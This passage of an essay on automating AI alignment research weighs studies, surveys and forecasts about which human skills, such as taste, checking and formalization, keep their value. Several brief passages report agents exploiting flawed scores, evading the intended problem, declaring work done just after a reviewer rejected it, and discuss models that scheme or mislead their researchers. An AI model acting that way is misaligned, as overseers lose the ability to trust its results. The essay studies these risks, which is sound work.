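The scores varied more between papers than between models. In *Conditional Misalignment*, a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes seems harmless until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The tested models proposed the obvious follow-ups, such as changing the share of harmful recipes. None connected the finding to inoculation prompting, the safety technique studied in the five experiments they missed. Even after the researchers revealed one of those experiments, the models rarely found any of the others.

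A good experiment counts as a miss if the original researchers did not run it, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor taste. One model suggested reversing the fish recipes, so that only the fish dishes were harmless, to test whether the trigger depends on fish in particular. The researchers thought this idea was reasonable.

The study is also small, with four papers and four runs per model. The original post said that Claude Haiku 4.5 remembered a paper published after the model's release. A commenter pointed out the error, and the researchers accepted the correction and ran a new check. They and the commenter concluded that memory had probably not affected the scores, though the commenter was still worried about the small samples.

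### Judging whole projects

Models do worse when they have to choose or judge a whole project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude had written, then tested whether models could predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice 77% of the time.

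Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about chance level. Agreement reached 68% when they had discussed a proposal and felt confident. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores. The test therefore covers only relatively clear cases and measures agreement between researchers, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

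*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI agents with the papers a whole research community published. The agents, which could search only papers published by the end of 2025, wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI. The researchers measured how closely these matched papers from the first eight months of 2026, using how closely those papers matched one another as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the papers they cited and 18% in their ideas. The models often identified the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

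To test whether unmatched proposals, those nobody else had made, might be missed opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which suggests that most were weaker ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) found that models often consistently preferred different next steps from those a paper's authors recommended, though this does not show whose choices were better.

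Agents can also misjudge when to stop. R&D World describes an experiment in which one agent declared its project finished seven hours early, just after its own AI reviewer rejected the work. Another spent its whole $3,000 budget in about two days and left roughly 100 hours unused.

### When trying everything replaces choosing well

One explanation for these mixed results is that short experiments make taste less necessary. Wen and colleagues suggest that a varied set of attempts may work as well as good judgment if only the final result counts. In the August study, 150 attempts at 30 minutes each took about 75 hours of training. If each attempt had taken a week, the same search would have needed almost three years on one processor. Ruling out half of the ideas in advance would save a researcher about a day and a half in the first case and well over a year in the second.

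Human judgment about what to try should therefore keep more of its value where experiments are slow or expensive. Chen and colleagues expect this to affect alignment, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed. If that works, it would reduce the value of this judgment as well.

### Work without an agreed score

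The studies of automated researchers cover only problems for which people had already defined a numerical measure of success, and some of the most important alignment questions have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how an automated research programme would eventually have to estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Errors in that estimate could go unnoticed. Success on sycophancy benchmarks is weak evidence of how well agents would make this estimate, or how much a skilled person would add.

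The tests of taste have a similar gap. Anthropic's judge was shown how a session ended hours or days later, and *IdeaTaste* compares proposals with papers from the following eight months, so neither can identify a choice that looks odd now but proves important in five years. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and others, used how quickly a paper gains citations to estimate its value. Models predicted citation speed badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of value.

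The choice of weak-to-strong supervision is an example. The agents nearly closed the performance gap between two small models, but it may take years to learn whether this helps people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. If it does not, the mistake was choosing this problem, and a higher score could not have revealed that.

### Ratings for alignment research

| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
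|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost | Agents wrote the code, trained the models and ran the experiments for a few dollars an hour |
| Tool operation | No evidence | Agents did worse with a fixed workflow, but nobody has compared people who are good and bad at running them |
| Specification | Gained | Detailed human direction led to much harder benchmarks, though in only a few runs |
| Checking | Gained | Agents exploited flawed scores and AI monitors missed cheating, but nobody has measured how much more skilled people catch |
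| Problem choice | Lost for the next experiment on a scored task; no evidence for choosing the question | The best model beat experts at designing quick experiments; models still trail people in judging whole proposals, but nobody has tested whose choices pay off in the long run |
| New evidence | No evidence | Agents can run most alignment experiments themselves, and nobody has measured the value of data that only people can supply, such as expert judgments |

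## Surveys and arguments about which skills alignment researchers should build

Besides these experiments, alignment researchers deciding what to learn can use reports from employers and scientists, and arguments about which work AI will take over next.

### What employers call scarce

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its report, *AI safety talent needs in 2026*, covers AI companies, think tanks, safety organizations, government bodies and funders. John Teichman did all the interviews and summarized his impressions, so the report gives almost no figures on how many employers named each skill. Most interviews concerned technical work, so the conclusions about policy jobs rest on fewer conversations.

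Alignment research is mainly short of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organizations with money to hire turn down promising candidates. These organizations look for people who can set a research agenda and work with little guidance from the start. To judge this, they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's endorsement, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

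Research taste was perhaps the hardest skill to find and teach. Employers used the term to include keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant help. They also wanted people who could quickly find their way around large codebases and communicate across teams. At AI companies, some safety staff build new methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders cannot practise this work, so companies mostly give these jobs to their own engineers.

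MATS distinguishes "Iterators," who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, from "Connectors," who create new lines of research. Technical employers currently prefer Iterators, but most expect Connectors to become more valuable and Iterators less valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments.

The interviewees also said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and the team later has to rewrite it. If so, the tools have made the ability to check code more valuable. This is the managers' impression, and MATS did not measure it. Chess computers helped weaker players most, but those players practised with the machines rather than having the machines play for them.

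### What scientists say AI has changed

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey of scientists in general, conducted by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half of the 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain used AI every day. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

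About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. In a random sample of this size, a 16-point gap would be far too large to be chance. But the survey recruited respondents through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, as Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

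Nearly nine in ten of the people who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and 45 minutes of checking.

A growing backlog does not by itself show which skill has become more valuable. Choosing among ideas matters more if AI suggests many weak ones, but more equipment would help most if the ideas are good and laboratory time is short. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says it did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

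About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* found from publication records that the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, as Requarth (2026) reports in *AI won't fix a broken system*. If AI draws many people towards the same questions, someone who can spot a good question that others have missed may become more useful, though neither study tested this.

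Records of what scientists ask AI to do avoid some of the problems of self-reports. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a new area, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests, for instance to have an answer clarified, checked or revised, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. This suggests expertise is still useful for checking AI's answers, but the researchers did not establish whether the follow-ups caught errors.

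These results apply only partly to alignment research. Most of its experiments run on computers, so laboratory work rarely slows it down. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test ideas entirely on computers but still need computing power and good benchmarks. In alignment, designing those benchmarks takes a lot of human work.

### What the answers show about future value

Hiring needs show which skills are scarce under current working arrangements. Supervisors are scarce partly because many juniors want to enter a fast-growing field. If agents take over the juniors' work, organizations may hire fewer juniors and need less supervision. Skill at supervising people could therefore lose value even if AI never learns to do it. It would keep its value if supervising agents takes much the same judgment, as the MATS interviewees seemed to expect.

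The people interviewed also have a stake in the answers. Senior staff were judging the value of seniority, and MATS, which recommends longer assessments and better training placements, runs a training program. The answers may still be right, but employers' hiring decisions would be stronger evidence than their forecasts.

Nobody has published a thorough check of earlier forecasts. When a reader commenting on the MATS report asked how well its 2024 predecessor had held up, a MATS team member replied that they had not formally assessed this, but thought its categories were still sound and that demand had shifted towards Connectors. Comparing the 2024 forecasts with the jobs that organizations later filled would show how much weight to give the new forecasts.

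Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence. In a survey for the ChatGPT study, 97.6% of respondents expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents were asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers measure optimism and cannot show which skills will be scarce.

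### Formalizing concerns and setting direction

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), written for a team that does and funds alignment research, Africa argues that AI automates a task sooner if its results are easy to check, the task is well specified, feedback is quick, training data are plentiful and the work draws on few fields. He uses these criteria to sort alignment work into four categories.

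| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady progress, probably slower in theory than in machine learning |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI may double researchers' speed, with no larger change within 18 months |
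| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should focus on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa considers formalization the main bottleneck. In three of the five research agendas he discusses, researchers said they had not yet found the right precise questions. An AI model can suggest 20 ways to define a vague worry, but a person still has to recognize which one captures it. For example, a researcher might define an AI's "persona" as a pattern in its internal activity or as a state to which its behaviour keeps returning. The two definitions would lead to different experiments.

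He therefore advises funders to stop paying for implementation and to support open-ended work, formalization, tools and researchers with good taste. He thinks his own team should focus on formalization and strategy.

Nine months later, his forecast about execution looks right, since agents now do this work on scored alignment problems. He seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would progress in theory. He expected AI to automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months after practical machine learning, and people to remain essential to it for longer, but by October AI was solving many open mathematical problems.

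Africa acknowledges that the evidence on formalization is thinner. The most direct test since then, the experiment on building benchmarks with and without human direction, covered only a few runs. Half of the 18 months he wrote about has passed. He says he could be wrong if, for example, better ways to check claims about alignment emerge or taste turns out to be a product of general reasoning ability.

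His advice also conflicts with what employers want now, since they still prefer people who execute quickly. Both could be right if execution is useful this year but nearly worthless in two years. A funder paying for a three-year doctorate has to consider that later drop in value, while a laboratory hiring for the next six months does not.

### Work that people evaluate well and poorly

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, asks which alignment work people can check well enough to entrust to AI. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

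- **"Number go up" work** has a clear numerical measure, such as a sycophancy score.
- **Normal science** requires people to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here and thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work.
- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue. Examples include overall safety strategies and proposals for supervising AI that nobody can yet test.

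These categories do not depend on how much abstract thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because experimenters could test its predictions.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable alignment research first and using it to make the rest of the research easier to evaluate. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether a debate between two AI systems helps a human judge find the truth. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

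On this view, AI should replace people soonest in work that people can check. Conceptual work would need people for longer, but people are not very good at it. In the TASTE study, safety researchers agreed about proposals hardly more often than chance until they discussed them. This also complicates Africa's advice to fund people with good taste, because if experts cannot agree on which proposals are good, funders will struggle to identify the people with good judgment.

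The boundary between the categories can move. Carlsmith notes that researchers could only theorize about deceptive alignment until models became capable enough for experiments. When someone finds a way to test an idea that others could only debate, the idea moves into the part of the field where errors can be found. This skill is close to what Africa calls formalization, and making ideas testable is a stronger reason to learn it than the claim that AI will be slow to do so.

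### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about work that cannot be tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a chain of AI generations in which each model helps estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Scientists usually find and correct errors over time, but a wrong estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before they do.

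Their central concern is tasks that have no clear criteria and that people consistently misjudge, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world. An AI trained on people's approval would learn to produce answers that look right to them, so the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that someone is testing it.

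Combining many studies into one estimate is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of failing to detect a scheming model. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and every study fails if the theory is wrong. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Someone who read each study carefully and found no mistake could still miss this shared dependence.

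Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do most of this judging at first, deciding whether the experiments cover enough situations, whether a model has merely learned to score well and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Later, people would act more like a funding body reviewing grants. These are skills in checking and specification, but unlike with code or a p-value, nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

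The argument does not show that experienced people can do this well. Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training judges carefully would help but would probably not be enough, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Using this experiment to compare people with different training would directly measure the value of checking. Reviewers could also learn from the errors they missed, which real safety assessments rarely allow.

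Anthropic's August study partly addresses the concern about flawed reviewers because it used a benchmark instead of a person's judgment to determine which method was better. But people still had to decide that the benchmark was a good stand-in for the behaviour they cared about, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that kind of judgment to go wrong.

### Turning problems into scores

*Takes on automating alignment* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same strengths and weaknesses. Because agents do long tasks well when they can track their progress, the post advises alignment researchers to begin by turning a problem into one with a score that agents can raise. The score can measure alignment itself or something that would help alignment indirectly if improved.

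One case is filtering harmful examples out of a model's training data, scored by the reduction in bad behaviour per example removed. Such a score needs careful design. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tests. One filter removes 100 examples and cuts this to 18%, while another removes 10,000 and cuts it to 2%. The first scores 0.02 percentage points per example and the second 0.0018, so an agent would choose the first, although it leaves the model misbehaving nine times as often. A researcher could avoid this by setting a maximum rate of misbehaviour and asking for the filter that reaches it with the fewest removals.

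According to the post, agents may exploit a careless score, and its advice is to keep the final test data out of their reach and plant traps to detect cheating. But in the April study of weak-to-strong supervision, agents got around the intended problem on the mathematics and coding data despite Anthropic's substantial efforts to prevent this. The researchers therefore let them improve their methods only on a third dataset, of people's preferences between chat responses.

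This position differs from that of Bowkis and colleagues mainly over how much of alignment can be measured. If most of it can, designing scores would be the most useful skill, and agents would do nearly everything else. If the most dangerous failures are hard to measure, good scores could speed up the easier work while making researchers too confident about the rest. Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures that agents have reduced so far, so those results do not settle the question.

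### Will people stay better at choosing problems?

One objection to investing in taste is that AI may soon match people at it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests creating training data for research taste. He also suggests avoiding the need for taste by letting models try many things, filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones. Codreanu told Gamble that he is "bullish" about AI helping to decide which hypotheses to test, for instance by scoring them on feasibility, novelty and expected value.

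Filtering results still requires someone to recognize which are important, and replication cannot entirely replace that judgment. Replication shows that a result is repeatable, but not that the experiment measured what the researchers thought it did. The seven computational studies that favoured the wrong reaction mechanism agreed with one another because they shared a weakness.

Choosing experiments also depends partly on values. Codreanu gives the example of choosing between an easy experiment with a modest result and an expensive one that might matter much more. An AI might predict both outcomes better than a person, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In alignment, this includes deciding how much danger justifies delaying a model. That decision takes authority and a view of what matters, so practising research taste alone would not give anyone a role in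 it.

Models already choose quick experiments well but are still worse than experienced researchers at judging whole projects. Leike argues that even if the harder parts of taste resist automation, researchers will accomplish far more once AI does the engineering. Taste would then complement the tool, as Africa expects, but only as long as trying every option takes more resources than choosing among them.

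### What if the advantage lasts only months?

A researcher who spends a long time learning a skill may finish just as an agent becomes able to do the same work, as happened with writing Lean proofs.

Suppose a researcher spends half their time for six months learning to design evaluations, losing three months of other work. If the skill then raises their output by 25%, making up the loss takes another 12 months. If agents take over the skill eight months after the training ends, the researcher recovers only two of the three months. A one-month course at half time would take up two weeks of work, and the same 25% gain would make up for that in two months. Skills that people can learn quickly or while doing useful work are therefore a better choice when the advantage will be short-lived.

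This calculation treats all months as equally important, but they may not be if, as Carlsmith fears, there is a period when alignment research falls behind the development of more capable systems. A skill that helps for eight months during that period could matter more than one that helps for years afterwards. This argument depends on the period arriving soon enough for the researcher to use the skill, which nobody can predict with confidence.

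### Can people learn to check without doing the work?

Osmani writes in *Earning taste and judgment* that he gained almost all of his judgment as a software engineer by writing routine code, fixing bugs and solving problems thousands of times. Agents now do much of that work, so he thinks junior engineers will have to acquire judgment deliberately. The same problem arises in the learning-by-doing model.

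Alignment may be especially exposed to a future shortage of senior researchers. Employers already hire few people who need supervision, and they expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If funders also follow Africa's advice and stop paying for implementation, fewer people will get the experience that produced today's senior researchers. Hiring fewer juniors now will also leave the field with fewer supervisors later, and MATS found that supervisors are the main bottleneck.

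The loss could be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Juniors may learn faster by examining many results from agents than by spending weeks debugging one experiment, provided somebody tells them which results were wrong. And if AI soon does the checking as well, the field may not need a new generation of human checkers. Basing policy on that forecast is risky, because a field that stops training people cannot quickly reverse the decision if the forecast is wrong.

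Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others asked for four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Short trials help employers find people who already have judgment, while longer apprenticeships can help people develop it.

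### How alignment differs from the other fields

Researchers in most of the other fields can settle some disputes without relying on opinion, though how many varies by field.

| Field | What can show that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Chess | The result of the game |
| Structural biology | A measured structure |
| Computational chemistry | A measured reaction |
| Mathematics | A proof checker, once people agree on the statement |
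| Genomics | Sometimes an experiment or samples from the patient's family |
| Statistics | Simulated data with a known answer, but often nothing for the real question |
| Alignment | Benchmarks for known failures, but no agreed test for whether a capable model is hiding its aims |

Other fields also lack an agreed test. The teams that studied red cards, for example, had no correct answer to compare their results with. But a wrong answer about red cards does little harm, and other researchers can correct it later. Bowkis and colleagues stress that the decisive test of a model's aims is to give it real power and see what it does, which is the test developers most want to avoid.

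Developers can train AI directly on games won or proofs accepted, so AI improves fastest where such tests exist. Alignment research lacks such a test, so people may keep their role in it for longer. But they may keep it merely because nobody can show that an AI would do the work better, or that people do it well. How long people keep doing a task is therefore weaker evidence of their skill in alignment than in chess or mathematics.

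Alignment researchers may be testing the same kind of AI they use as a tool, such as when they use one model to study a similar model or to help judge its successor. They therefore have to consider whether the tool is deliberately misleading them, which chess players don't have to do with an engine. Carlsmith notes that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI. If a model might be scheming, he would use it, if at all, only for work whose results people can check very reliably. This makes testable work safer to automate and increases the need for people, or independent tools, to check the rest.

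Independent tools for checking alignment agents' work are hard to find. Chemists can check a density functional calculation against coupled cluster, but alignment agents may share training data, methods and even parameters, so a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. A human reviewer brings a different background but can read far less of the work than another agent could. According to Bowkis and colleagues, pressure to review a lot of research quickly would make reviewers even more likely to miss errors.

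AI is also automating successive steps of alignment research within months of each other. Anthropic's studies of one scored problem and of ten alignment failures appeared four months apart. MATS finished its interviews before either study appeared, and Africa wrote a month before the first. An alignment researcher who started a doctorate during the MATS interviews saw both results before the end of the first year, whereas statisticians had decades to see which skills their software did not replace.
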